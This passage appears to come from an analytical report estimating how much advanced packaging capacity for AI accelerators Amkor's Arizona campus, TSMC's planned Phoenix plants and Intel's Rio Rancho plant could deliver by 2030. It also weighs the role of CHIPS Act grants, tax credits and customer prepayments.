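To meet the same deadline, TSMC must start building its packaging plants before the end of 2026. If the plants are on land adjoining its fabs, it may instead be able to count them as part of the fabs.

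### Federal money and customers' commitments

Federal support could cover nearly half the cost of Amkor's first phase, an investment of roughly $3.5 billion. The $407 million grant covers about 12%, and a full 35% tax credit would add $1.2 billion, about three times as much as the better-known grant. On the full $12 billion campus, the credit could be worth ten times as much as the grant.

Faust told analysts in February that the grants and credits would follow the spending, so Amkor has to finance much of the construction first. Customers are helping to fund it. In July 2026, Amkor (2026) announced a $1.5 billion multi-year agreement with Nvidia that includes a prepayment for expanding US capacity. Other agreements can involve upfront investment or take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Amkor's ten-year agreement with TSMC, covered in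 Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026), is another likely source of work.

When Amkor broke ground in 2025, it named the CHIPS programme, the tax credit, and state and local governments as supporters. When it announced the larger phase 2 in 2026, it said that customers' commitments had already exceeded the cleanroom space in phase 1, and it didn't mention federal support. Companies have reasons to emphasise customers when talking to investors, and Amkor was probably still counting on the tax credit. But customer commitments grew between the two announcements, while the grant did not. The extra capacity is therefore easier to attribute to customer demand, with federal money making it cheaper to build.

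The grant is a weak explanation for Intel's original decision to build, because Intel announced its $3.5 billion investment in New Mexico packaging in May 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. The $500 million award equals about a seventh of that investment, and Intel finalised the award ten months after Fab 9 opened. Intel may still have expected subsidies in 2021, since Congress was already debating them. Federal support could matter more for what Intel adds next, because its manufacturing division lost $10.3 billion in 2025 and government cash helps it keep investing. Intel also plans to claim the tax credit, according to Arizona Technology Council's *Intel Finalizes $7.86B Funding Award under U.S. CHIPS Act*.

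TSMC's award has an even weaker link to packaging. The company accepted its grant for fabs before it announced any US packaging plants of its own, and it announced those plants while the administration was threatening tariffs on imported chips. The grant may have helped indirectly, because the fabs give the packaging plants a nearby supply of processor dies. No published estimate separates that effect from those of the tariff threat, the tax credit or customers' demand for packaging in the United States.

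## How much can Amkor's Arizona plant deliver by 2030?

Amkor's campus in Peoria, Arizona, will probably have a capacity of about 30,000 wafers per month (wpm) at the end of 2030, with a plausible range of 14,500 to 40,000. Perhaps half of that would go to AI accelerators. These estimates rest on an official capacity figure for an earlier, smaller version of the plant, a remark by Amkor's chief executive, and the floor area of buildings that Amkor has yet to finish or start.

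### A plan that grew sixfold

Amkor announced the plant in November 2023 as a $2 billion project, with Apple as its first and largest customer. It hoped to start production within two to three years, or by late 2026 at the latest. Amkor has since delayed the start twice, to early 2028, and raised its planned investment to about $12 billion. Part of the delay is because Amkor is now building a much larger plant than it first announced.

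The plan for phase 2 has changed most. In March 2026 Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, expected phase 2 to be about the same size as phase 1, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Details $7B Arizona Expansion, Advanced Packaging Push Under New CEO*. By September its planned cleanroom was nearly twice as large as phase 1's. Amkor's managers attributed the increase to growing demand and progress with TSMC and Nvidia, according to AllMind's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (AMKR) Presents at Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology Conference* (2026). The 170-acre site has room for more buildings, but none of them could add significant capacity by 2030.

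Only phase 1 is under construction. In the spring of 2026 Amkor was finishing the foundations and preparing to put up the steel frame, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amkor should complete the building around mid-2027 and can then move in the equipment.

The spending so far suggests a tight schedule. In February, Engel told analysts that phase 1 would take about half of the $7 billion then planned, and that about 60% of that half would go to construction, which implies a construction budget of about $2.1 billion. *What Does Amkor Do?* (Sean, 2026), an analysis of the company's latest quarterly filing, reports that Amkor had incurred $553 million of costs in Arizona by the end of September. That is about a quarter of the construction budget, with roughly nine months left. To finish on time, Amkor would have to complete more than $170 million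 of work a month. That pace is possible because the most expensive part of a cleanroom building is often the air handling, power and piping, which contractors install after the frame is up.

Amkor has also lowered its forecast for 2026 capital spending across all its sites. In July the forecast was $2.5–3.0 billion, according to Amkor's *Form 8-K* (2026). IT-Times' *Amkor Technology im Fokus* (2026) reports that Amkor cut it to about $2.5 billion in October. To reach even the lower figure, Amkor would have to spend almost $1.3 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $548 million in the third. In 2025 Amkor spent less than it forecast because payments for Arizona slipped into 2026.

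These totals are a poor guide to progress on the site, however, because Amkor pays its contractors and suppliers some time after they do the work. At the end of June it owed them $621 million for capital projects, up from $244 million six months earlier. Engel said in February that the equipment spending in 2026 was for Korea and Taiwan, so Amkor has yet to buy most of the tools for Arizona.

Quartr's *Amkor Technology (AMKR) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) gives 2027 as the start of production, earlier than Engel's target. Amkor expects the new plant to start reducing its profits in 2027 and the effect to shrink as production grows in 2028, according to Quartr's *Amkor Technology*. That pattern would fit hiring and trial runs in late 2027 and volume production from early 2028, so the two dates may refer to different stages. Engel's later date is safer to use, and a further delay of a few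 months would barely affect capacity at the end of 2030.

### Two figures for phase 1

The Commerce Department and Amkor's chief executive have given very different capacities for nominally the same plant. Both figures are design capacities, meaning what the plant could process once fully equipped and running.

| | Federal award | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | March 2026 |
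| What it covers | The plant as then planned | Phase 1 at full scale |
| Investment | $1.7 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| Wafers per month | About 14,500 | About 25,000 |
| Investment per wpm | $117,000 | $140,000 |
| Units per month | About 3.7 million | No figure |

The lower figure is better sourced because it comes from NIST's summary of the final award. The higher figure, 25,000, comes from a single second-hand report, MarketBeat's software-generated account of an investor conference. Quartr's summary of Amkor's investor day two months later includes revenue and profit targets for phase 1 but no wafer figure.

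Still, 25,000 wpm is the more likely of the two figures for the plant Amkor is now building. Investment in phase 1 has roughly doubled since the award, to $3.5 billion, which would pay for about 30,000 wpm at the original cost per wafer. A capacity of 25,000 wpm implies that each unit of capacity has become about a fifth more expensive, which is plausible given construction inflation and the larger, more complex packages that customers now want. The larger budget probably explains most of the gap between the two figures.

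Some of the discrepancy could come from how wafers are counted. Amkor says the campus will do wafer bumping, probing (testing dies while they are still on the wafer), assembly and final test. Processor wafers that arrive for bumping and interposer wafers are both 300 mm wafers, but only interposer wafers count toward 2.5D capacity. If Engel's figure of 25,000 wafers per month includes wafers that Amkor will only bump or probe, the plant's 2.5D capacity is smaller, so the figure is best treated as the upper limit for phase 1.

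### Who has paid for capacity

TSMC is the most important partner, because its fabs in nearby Phoenix will make many of the dies that Amkor packages. In February 2026, Engel said only that discussions with TSMC were continuing (LSEG transcript). The ten-year agreement followed in June (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a joint expansion that would bring a more complete chip supply chain to the country. Ten years is long enough to justify buying specialised equipment, but we can't infer from the contract's length how many wafers TSMC will send each month, or how many will be for accelerators.

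Accounts differ on how much of Nvidia's $1.5 billion agreement, announced in July, is cash for Arizona. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the whole sum as a prepayment for US capacity. *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (Evertiq, 2026) instead gives $1.5 billion as the value of a multi-year agreement to develop packaging and test technology. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agreement includes a prepayment.

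On any of these readings, Nvidia will be a major customer. Amkor told investors in May that it expected phase 1 to bring in $1 billion of annual revenue by 2030, and the Nvidia agreement is worth $1.5 billion. If Nvidia used that up evenly over five years, it would account for 30% of phase 1's expected annual revenue.

Other customers are paying in advance too. Amkor expects about $1.9 billion in customer advances over the 12 months from October 2026, according to Sean, and a separate agreement signed that month should bring about $1.3 billion in 2027. The two sums may overlap. The $1.9 billion probably includes the Nvidia money, and some of the rest could be for Korea, where at least one customer is helping to pay for capacity. But the amounts are large enough to change how Amkor finances the plant. Advances of $1.9 billion, plus the federal grant and a full tax credit, would total about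 $3.5 billion, the estimated cost of phase 1.

In May, Amkor still presented phase 2 as dependent on firmer commitments from customers. By September, those commitments exceeded all of phase 1's capacity. A customer that has prepaid for capacity has a strong reason to use it, so phase 1 is unlikely to stand empty. Prepayments are weaker evidence of which products the plant will package, because Nvidia also sells server CPUs and network chips and could use its share of the plant for those.

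### Phone chips, CPUs or accelerators?

The federal award strongly suggests that Amkor did not originally plan the plant mainly for accelerators. Dividing 3.7 million units a month by 14,500 wafers gives about 255 units per wafer. Under the usual formula for dies per wafer, each unit would have an area of about 240 square millimetres, or 15 mm per side, which is close to the size of a phone processor's package. A 5.5-reticle accelerator package, the common measure for comparing plants, is about 20 times as large, and only ten fit on a wafer. If all 14,500 wafers carried accelerators of that size, the plant would produce 145,000 a month, or 4% of the official number of units.

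At least 96% of the units must therefore be something other than accelerators. Accelerators' share of the *wafers* could still be large, because one wafer of phone chips holds as many units as dozens of wafers of accelerators. If all 3.7 million units come from the 14,500 wafers, the average is about 255 units per wafer. At that average, accelerators could take up to 16% of the wafers if the smaller products average 300 units per wafer, or up to half if they average 500.

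They could even take up all of them. NIST describes the units as passing through the plant's "assembly and test equipment", so they could include chips packaged at other plants and only tested in Peoria. They could also include ordinary flip-chip packages, which need no interposer and so might not appear in the wafer count. The official figures show that the plant was meant to handle a great many small chips, but not how much 2.5D capacity would be left for accelerators.

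Amkor's revenue target offers a second test. If phase 1 earned $1 billion a year from the official 44 million units, each unit would bring in about $22, a believable average for a mix of mostly small chips. If phase 1 instead used all of its 25,000 wpm for accelerators, at the yield and utilisation assumed for other plants, it would finish about 2.5 million a year and bring in only $400 of revenue for each. That would have to pay for assembly, testing and probably the substrate. According to Sean, materials alone cost Amkor the equivalent of 51% of its sales in the third quarter of 2026.

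$400 seems low for such a large and difficult package, so Amkor was probably not planning to fill phase 1 with accelerators when it set the target. Alternatively, the target could be cautious, or Amkor might do only the cheaper on-substrate step for some customers, using modules that TSMC has already assembled. Amkor also set the target two months before the Nvidia agreement, which may have changed the product mix.

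Even Amkor's most advanced lines will not necessarily package accelerators. Engel said in March that the company treats 2.5D packaging and high-density fan-out (HDFO) as one pool of capacity, because it can move equipment between them. HDFO does much the same job as a silicon interposer, using fine wiring that Amkor builds up in thin layers around the dies. According to LSEG's transcript, the HDFO products Amkor was launching in 2026 were PC chips and data-centre CPUs. CPUs could easily take up a good part of the Arizona lines as well. The same flexibility would let Amkor switch lines to accelerators if accelerator customers paid more.

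There is no public figure for how much of the plant Apple will use. As the largest customer of the original plant, it might have wanted anything from a third of the 14,500 wpm to nearly all of it. The same number of wafers would take up between 20% and 58% of the larger phase 1. Phones and tablets are still Amkor's largest market, with 37% of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 26% for computing, which includes PCs as well as data centres. Customers from all of Amkor's markets, including cars and consumer electronics, came to the groundbreaking in Arizona.

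Computing will probably make up a larger share of the work in Arizona than at Amkor's other plants. Engel said in March that computing customers were especially keen to have a US option, and Amkor told investors in May that the plant would make a small range of high-value products. Packaging is likely to cost more in Arizona than in Asia, and a company selling accelerators for tens of thousands of dollars can absorb the difference more easily than a phone maker. Apple has political reasons to use the plant, but it can satisfy them without moving most of its packaging there.

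Based on this evidence, a central guess is that accelerators will use half of the campus's capacity, with Apple and CPU makers sharing most of the rest. A quarter is a reasonable low estimate, because it is slightly below the 30% of revenue that Nvidia's agreement could represent and allows for Nvidia using some of its capacity for other chips. Three-quarters is a reasonable high estimate if accelerators remain scarce and TSMC sends Amkor mainly accelerator work.

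### Phase 2 comes late

Amkor announced 60,000 square metres of cleanroom for phase 2 but no wafer capacity. If phase 2 handles as many wafers per square metre as phase 1, it would add about 45,000 wafers per month and bring the campus total to about 70,000.

The budget is compatible with that. Phase 2 should cost about $8.5 billion, or $187,000 per wpm, a third more than phase 1. At phase 1's cost per wpm, the same money would buy about 61,000 wpm, so Amkor is either allowing for higher prices or planning more equipment for each wafer. Larger packages would be one reason to need more equipment, since they take longer to assemble and test.

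The number of jobs is harder to reconcile with 70,000 wpm. The plant in the federal award was to employ 2,000 people to process 14,500 wpm, or about seven wafers a month per worker. Amkor expects the whole campus to employ just over 3,500, which would mean 20 wafers a month per worker at 70,000 wpm. Amkor says Arizona will be its most automated site, and companies' job forecasts are rarely precise, but a near tripling of output per worker is still a reason to suspect that scaling by floor area gives too high a figure, or that the two wafer counts measure different things.

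The plant's output in 2030 depends more on its schedule than on its final size, because Amkor does not expect to finish the phase 2 building until the end of 2029. Amkor has allowed six to nine months between finishing the phase 1 building and starting production there. The same interval would put phase 2's first output in the second half of 2030, leaving only a few months to increase volume before the end of the year.

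Phase 2's products will already have passed their customers' qualification tests, according to Quartr, so Amkor can copy working lines instead of proving new ones. It could also install equipment in part of the building before the rest is finished. But construction has not begun, and the start of phase 1 has already moved more than once.

The table gives three estimates of capacity in December 2030. The last row converts each estimate into accelerators per year, assuming the common size of 5.5 reticles and the yield and utilisation of an established plant.

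| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (wpm) | 14,500 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Phase 2 (wpm) | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Total (wpm) | 14,500 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Share for accelerators | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Accelerator capacity (wpm) | 3,600 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Accelerators per year at that rate | 0.4 million | 1.5 million | 3 million |

The low case assumes that the official figure is a better measure of phase 1's packaging capacity than Engel's number, either because Engel's includes other kinds of wafers or because Amkor equips the building slowly. It also assumes that phase 2 opens too late to contribute. The central case has phase 1 at full scale almost three years after it opens. This matches Amkor's expectations, because the company is aiming for a gross margin above 30% at full scale and expects to reach that margin by 2030. Phase 2 then has about a ninth of its equipment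 running. The high case requires Amkor to finish phase 2 on time and equip a third of it within a year.

The product mix adds more uncertainty than the number of wafers. Total capacity in the high case is less than three times that in the low case, but accelerator capacity is eight times as large. A single decision by Nvidia or Apple about what to package in Arizona could therefore affect accelerator capacity more than a year's delay to phase 2.

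The campus's total output in 2030 would be lower than its December rate implies. If phase 1 grew from 20,000 wpm in January to 25,000 by the middle of the year, and phase 2 added 5,000 only in the last three months, the campus would average about 24,000 wpm. With half of that going to accelerators, it would finish about 1.2 million accelerators in the year, compared with 1.5 million at the December rate. Almost all of them would come from phase 1, which counts as federally supported in the narrow sense. If phase 2 eventually reaches 45,000 wpm, more than half of the campus's capacity will arrive after 2030.

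## How much can TSMC's own packaging plants in Arizona deliver by 2030?

TSMC's first packaging plant in Phoenix will probably open about a year after Amkor's, which leaves it two years at most to expand before the end of 2030. A central estimate for December 2030 is 10,000 wafers per month (wpm), counting only wafers that go through the chip-on-wafer step. The plausible range is wide, from almost nothing to about 25,000 wpm, because TSMC has announced a target date for the first plant but no capacity for either of the two it has planned.

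### What TSMC has announced

The expansion that TSMC announced in March 2025 included the two packaging plants. TrendForce reported that in January 2026 the company was seeking permits for the first plant and a fourth fab, and had just bought more land in Arizona for $197 million. By April it had begun early construction on both the plant and the fab, a spokesperson confirmed in Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). This was before the tax credit's deadline at the end of 2026, but the start counts only if the work went beyond clearing the site.

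Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC operations executive, has given the most specific date. He told Reuters in April that TSMC would build "a CoWoS capability and 3D-IC capability there before 2029". (3D-IC is a general term for stacked chips, which at TSMC means SoIC.) Zhang called this a goal, and "capability" could mean anything from one working line to a full plant. His statement is reasonable evidence that a first line will be ready around the end of 2028, but not that the plant will be large by then.

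On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which he expected to pay for four or more plants, counting fabs and packaging plants together. This brought the total investment to $265 billion. Asked for a timetable, he said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the new total at 12 plants. That is four more than the six fabs and two packaging plants listed on TSMC's website, but it is unclear how many of the four will do packaging.

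The second packaging plant is unlikely to contribute by 2030. In October, TSMC planned to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas over the next few years, according to 张. Arizona's third, fourth and fifth fabs, its first packaging plant, and one fab each in Japan and Germany would already account for six overseas plants. When TSMC broke ground on the fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, its statement mentioned early construction work only on the first packaging plant (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). TSMC is also considering a site in Texas, but production there would not start until 2031 (Downing, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026).

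Funding is unlikely to limit the first plant. In July, Taiwan's government approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary for a fab and a packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). At the $140,000 per wpm that Amkor is paying for its first phase nearby, 10,000 wpm of packaging would cost $1.4 billion, or 7% of the transfer. TSMC's lines may cost more, since chip-on-wafer and SoIC need more precise equipment than much of Amkor's work, but packaging would still be a small part of the total cost.

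### What the Taiwanese press reports

Taiwanese newspapers have given more detail about the two plants, mostly from unnamed sources in the supply chain. All of it is unconfirmed.

In July 2025, the Commercial Times expected the first plant to run SoIC and chip-on-wafer lines and leave the on-substrate step to Amkor, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Arizona Fab Reportedly Meets Only 7% of U.S. Chip Demand* (2025). A month later, MoneyDJ described the first plant in the same way and added that the second would use CoPoS, TSMC's panel-based process. MoneyDJ expected construction to start in the second half of 2026 and production by 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025).

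Press reports disagree about where TSMC will build its first Arizona packaging plant. The Commercial Times linked the plant to TSMC's third fab. In December 2025 the Liberty Times reported that TSMC would instead use the area set aside for its sixth fab, because it could no longer wait for a new site outside the campus. Under that plan, equipment could start to arrive at the end of 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025). TSMC bought more land in January 2026, which makes the Liberty Times report more believable because the sixth fab could then go elsewhere.

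The reports have a mixed record so far. TSMC started building a few months earlier than MoneyDJ expected, and Zhang's target is compatible with production in 2028. But both 2025 reports on the first plant's processes expected Nvidia's Rubin to use SoIC. By June 2026, Tom's Hardware was linking Nvidia's move to 3D packaging with a later generation, Feynman. The newspapers may have better information about buildings and equipment than about customers' designs.

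If the second plant does use CoPoS, that is another reason to leave it out of the 2030 total. MoneyDJ expects large-scale CoPoS production in Taiwan around the end of 2028, earlier than Tom's Hardware does. Even on that schedule, TSMC would have only two years to stabilise a new process in Taiwan, copy it to Arizona and expand it there.

### When the first plant could reach volume production

TSMC's third Arizona fab reportedly broke ground in the second quarter of 2025 and is due to receive its equipment in September 2027, a little over two years later, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. If the packaging plant takes as long from April 2026, its equipment will arrive in the second half of 2028.

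A packaging plant should be quicker to build than a leading-edge fab because its cleanroom is simpler. The Liberty Times's date of late 2027 would allow about 20 months, which is fast but possible.

After the equipment arrives, TSMC has to install it, test it and get customers to approve products made on the new lines. At its packaging site in Chiayi, Taiwan, TSMC planned to move equipment into one building in 2026 and start mass production there in 2027. If Phoenix also takes about a year, volume production would start between late 2028 and the second half of 2029. Zhang's target is at the early end of this range. A start in the first half of 2029 seems more likely, and would leave 18 to 24 months for expansion before the end of 2030.

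### How large the plant could be

TSMC's plants in Taiwan are a rough guide to how much capacity it adds at a time. Tom's Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, reports that AP8, a converted display factory in Tainan, will have more than 40,000 wpm of CoWoS capacity by late 2026. It puts SoIC capacity at close to 10,000 wpm for AP6 in Zhunan and about 12,000 wpm for one part of AP7 in Chiayi. The comparison is only rough because SoIC and CoWoS lines use different equipment. AP8 is a fair upper limit for a single plant, but the first Arizona plant is unlikely to reach that size within two years because TSMC has fewer experienced packaging engineers and suppliers there.

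The output of the neighbouring fabs sets a looser limit. A 5.5-reticle accelerator package can hold two to four large processor dies plus memory, so the ten packages on one packaging wafer need 20 to 40 dies. If 70% of the roughly 63 dies on a processor wafer work, that wafer can supply between one and two packaging wafers.

TSMC reportedly made 60,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process across two or three fab phases in Taiwan, or 20,000 to 30,000 per phase. The second Arizona fab will use the same generation of technology. If it is about as large as one of those phases and makes accelerator dies on half of its wafers, it could supply enough dies for roughly 11,000 to 33,000 packaging wafers a month. TSMC and Amkor would have to share those dies, although TSMC could also fly in more from Taiwan. Local die supply therefore shouldn't prevent TSMC from packaging 10,000 wafers a month, but it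 could become a problem at 25,000 if Amkor were also packaging large numbers of accelerators.

Equipment orders would be a better guide than either comparison because they would show how many bonders TSMC intends to install. But installation is at least a year away, so TSMC may not have placed most of those orders yet.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of volume production | 2030 | First half of 2029 | End of 2028 |
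| Chip-on-wafer capacity in December 2030 (wpm) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Accelerators per year at that rate | 0.1 million | 1 million | 2.5 million |

The last row uses the same conversion as the estimates for Amkor. In the central case, the plant reaches about the size of one of TSMC's SoIC sites in Taiwan. The high case requires TSMC to meet Zhang's target with a full production line and then expand the plant to more than half the size of AP8 within two years. That would probably mean sending equipment to Arizona that its Taiwanese plants could have used sooner.

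Either a year's delay or installing SoIC lines first would be enough to produce the low case. Apple and AMD are likely SoIC customers, and the Commercial Times expected AMD to use it for Venice, a server CPU that TSMC will also make in Arizona. If SoIC lines come first, the plant could open on time and run at full capacity without finishing any accelerators. SoIC capacity should be excluded from the accelerator total either way, because accelerators with stacked dies still go through chip-on-wafer.

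The plant's average output over 2030 would be lower than its December rate. If chip-on-wafer capacity rose steadily from 5,000 to 10,000 wpm during the year, the plant would make enough modules for about 750,000 accelerators. All of these modules would count as federally supported only in the wide sense.

### How to avoid counting Amkor's work twice

If TSMC does chip-on-wafer in Phoenix and Amkor does the on-substrate step in Peoria, both companies can truthfully include the same accelerator in their capacity. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count each accelerator only at the plant that does chip-on-wafer, because the industry usually measures CoWoS capacity in Taiwan at that step.

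| Chip-on-wafer | On-substrate | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | Amkor, Arizona | TSMC, Arizona |
| TSMC, Arizona | TSMC, Arizona or Taiwan | TSMC, Arizona |
| Amkor, Arizona | Amkor, Arizona | Amkor, Arizona |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Amkor, Arizona | Taiwan |

How TSMC and Amkor will divide the work is uncertain. In 2024 they announced that Amkor would provide turnkey packaging, which would include chip-on-wafer. TSMC announced its own Arizona packaging plants later, and the reports that limit Amkor to the on-substrate step came after that. In April 2026 Zhang said that TSMC was still looking at what Amkor could offer and that there were "still some moving parts". The companies signed their ten-year agreement two months later.

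The timing suggests the arrangement could change as the plants open. Amkor plans to start production in early 2028, when TSMC will probably have no chip-on-wafer capacity in Arizona, so for the first year or so Amkor will have to do that step itself or finish modules from Taiwan. Finishing Taiwanese modules would let customers describe their accelerators as packaged in the United States, but it would not add to global chip-on-wafer capacity. Once TSMC's plant opens, Amkor could switch to finishing modules from Phoenix.

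The total depends heavily on how much of Amkor's capacity goes to TSMC's modules. The central estimates for accelerators are 15,000 wpm at Amkor and 10,000 wpm at TSMC. If Amkor does chip-on-wafer for all of its own accelerators and has separate capacity for TSMC's modules, the combined total is 25,000 wpm. If TSMC's modules take up 10,000 of Amkor's 15,000 wpm, the total is 15,000 wpm. No split has been published, so the midpoint of 20,000 wpm is a reasonable assumption, equivalent to about 2 million accelerators a year.

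## How much can Intel's New Mexico plant deliver by 2030?

Intel's plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, will probably package about 750,000 AI accelerators in 2030, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 2 million. The plant is already running, so construction delays matter less than they do in Arizona. The main uncertainty is what Intel will use it for, since Intel needs packaging for its own processors and is putting its largest announced packaging expansion in Malaysia. Intel publishes no capacity figure for the site, so the estimate is based on Intel's revenue guidance, the likely price of a package and a comparison with Amkor's plant.

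### What happens in Rio Rancho

Intel packages chips at Rio Rancho in two neighbouring buildings, Fab 9 and Fab 11X. Fab 9 stood idle from 2007 until Intel restarted it in January 2024, according to Ars Technica's *Intel is going all-in on advanced chip packaging* (2026). The site opened for Foveros, Intel's family of stacking processes, and now also handles EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate. About 2,700 people work there.

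Judging by Intel (2026), the Foveros line in Fab 9 works much like the chip-on-wafer step of CoWoS. It attaches chiplets, small dies that each do part of a processor's job, to a wafer of silicon interposers and then cuts the wafer into modules. Each module still needs a substrate and a final test, which Intel's description does not cover. In a 2024 press release, reposted by TechPowerUp, Intel described an "end-to-end manufacturing process" in New Mexico, but some modules may well be finished abroad.

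The location of the last packaging steps matters more for EMIB than for CoWoS. CoWoS joins the processor dies and HBM on an interposer wafer before attaching them to the substrate, while EMIB joins them on the substrate itself. An accelerator whose dies and memory are joined in Penang is therefore packaged in Malaysia, even if some of the dies were first stacked in Rio Rancho.

| Site | Work for Intel | Status | Where it counts |
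|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Rancho, New Mexico | Foveros and EMIB | Running since January 2024 | US, Intel |
| Penang, Malaysia | EMIB and Foveros | First phase running, formal opening in January 2027 | Malaysia |
| Vietnam | Foveros, assembly and test | Running and expanding | Vietnam |
| Amkor, Songdo, South Korea | EMIB under contract | Outsourced by Intel | South Korea |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | EMIB, reportedly planned | Plant opens in 2028 | US, Amkor |

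Penang is New Mexico's main competitor for new work. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that Intel's complex there cost about $7 billion, which is twice what Intel committed to packaging in New Mexico. *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产* (Li, 2026) reports that Intel plans to spend another $2.7 billion in Penang in 2027 and 2028 on equipment and automated lines for EMIB and Foveros Direct. Intel has announced no comparable sum for new packaging lines in Rio Rancho.

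Intel could free some space at its Rio Rancho plant by shifting PC processor work to Vietnam. TrendForce reports that Intel is moving advanced packaging and test technology there, including for its Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year* lists Amkor's Arizona plant as a future site for outsourced EMIB, but any accelerators Amkor packages there are already counted in the estimate for Amkor, so they add nothing to Intel's total.

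### EMIB-T reaches production

New Mexico's prospects in accelerators depend largely on EMIB-T, the version of EMIB suited to the newest HBM. In April 2026, no commercial product used EMIB-T, but Intel's Mark Gardner expected customers' designs to enter production "in the next year or two". By early December, Intel had begun making initial batches of the first, a package measuring about 120 × 120 mm for an unnamed customer, according to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (Kwon, 2026). Intel plans to raise production in 2027.

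Seok-Hee Lee, who runs Intel's packaging business and previously led SK hynix, told reporters at the same briefing that Intel had validated HBM from three suppliers for this class of package. The suppliers are presumably Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. HBM is scarce, and a customer with three possible sources is less likely to have finished processor dies waiting for memory. Each customer still has to test its chosen memory part in its own design.

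Intel's and TSMC's package sizes can't be reliably compared in reticles because the companies measure different things. Intel adds up the area of the processor and memory silicon, while TSMC measures the interposer beneath it, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Intel's figure of nine reticles therefore doesn't establish that its package is about 60% larger than the 5.5-reticle packages TSMC makes in volume. Physical size is easier to compare. At 120 mm square, the package has 2.25 times the area of the 80 mm package that Intel uses as its reference for the previous generation.

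Yield is less certain. In May 2026, TrendForce relayed reports that EMIB-T had reached a yield of about 90% in technology validation, the trials that come before volume production. In August, *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) also put the yield at 90%. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo called 90% a good milestone but warned that going from 90% to 98%, TSMC's target for CoWoS, is far harder than reaching 90% in the first place.

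Arithmetic supports him, assuming that faults at the bridges are the only cause of failure and occur independently. A 90% yield on packages with 20 bridges requires each bridge to work 99.5% of the time. A 98% yield requires 99.9%, so Intel would have to eliminate about four-fifths of the remaining faults. Packages with more bridges need each bridge to be even more reliable to reach the same yield. Intel's 2028 design has more than 38 bridges, and at 99.5% per bridge only about 82% of those packages would work.

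Lee said in December that yield was above Intel's target for the end of the year, but Intel gave no percentage for the 120 mm package. Kwon reports that Lee was referring to substrates, while Li reports that he was referring to the product. A good substrate yield is encouraging, but throwing away a bad substrate costs much less than throwing away an assembly that already holds processors and HBM. Lee named the main difficulties as warping, predicting how much the substrate's organic layers shrink, and the reliability of the tiny solder joints. Warping and solder joint failures can ruin a package after Intel has attached the expensive parts.

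EMIB-T seems likely to be a mature process by 2030, though probably with a lower yield than CoWoS on packages of the same size. The lower yield would not reduce Intel's output by much, but it could make customers reluctant to give Intel their most expensive designs while TSMC has capacity for them.

### Signed and reported customers

Microsoft is the only company that has publicly committed to EMIB for its own chips. Intel (2026) announced the agreement on 18 November, alongside other work on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, describes it as the first such public commitment. Neither company has specified the chip or the package. Microsoft designs both accelerators and CPUs for Azure, so even this agreement might not be entirely for accelerators.

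| Customer | Evidence | Product | Accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed, November 2026 | Custom Azure chips | Probably |
| Amazon | Foundry customer; packaging deal only reported | Trainium | Yes, if confirmed |
| Google | Reported | TPU due in 2027 | Yes, if confirmed |
| Meta | Reported | CPU due in 2028, possibly MTIA | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Has named EMIB and Foveros publicly; volume only reported | Part of the Feynman generation | Yes, if confirmed |
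| Cisco | Foundry customer | Not stated, probably network chips | Probably not |

Amazon is the hardest to classify. In April, Tom's Hardware, citing WIRED, reported that Intel was in talks with Amazon and Google. All three companies declined to comment. By December, Kwon was listing Amazon's cloud division among Intel's foundry customers, but a foundry customer may be buying wafers without packaging.

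The reports about Google are the most consistent. Several name a TPU due in 2027, although they disagree about which generation. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that Meta was considering EMIB for its MTIA accelerators, but the May 2026 report was about a CPU. If the later report is right, Meta would add to Intel's revenue but not to the number of accelerators Intel packages. According to Tom's Hardware, DIGITIMES reported that Intel would handle about a quarter of the packaging for Nvidia's Feynman GPUs. A quarter of Nvidia's volume would probably be more than Rio Rancho could handle alone.

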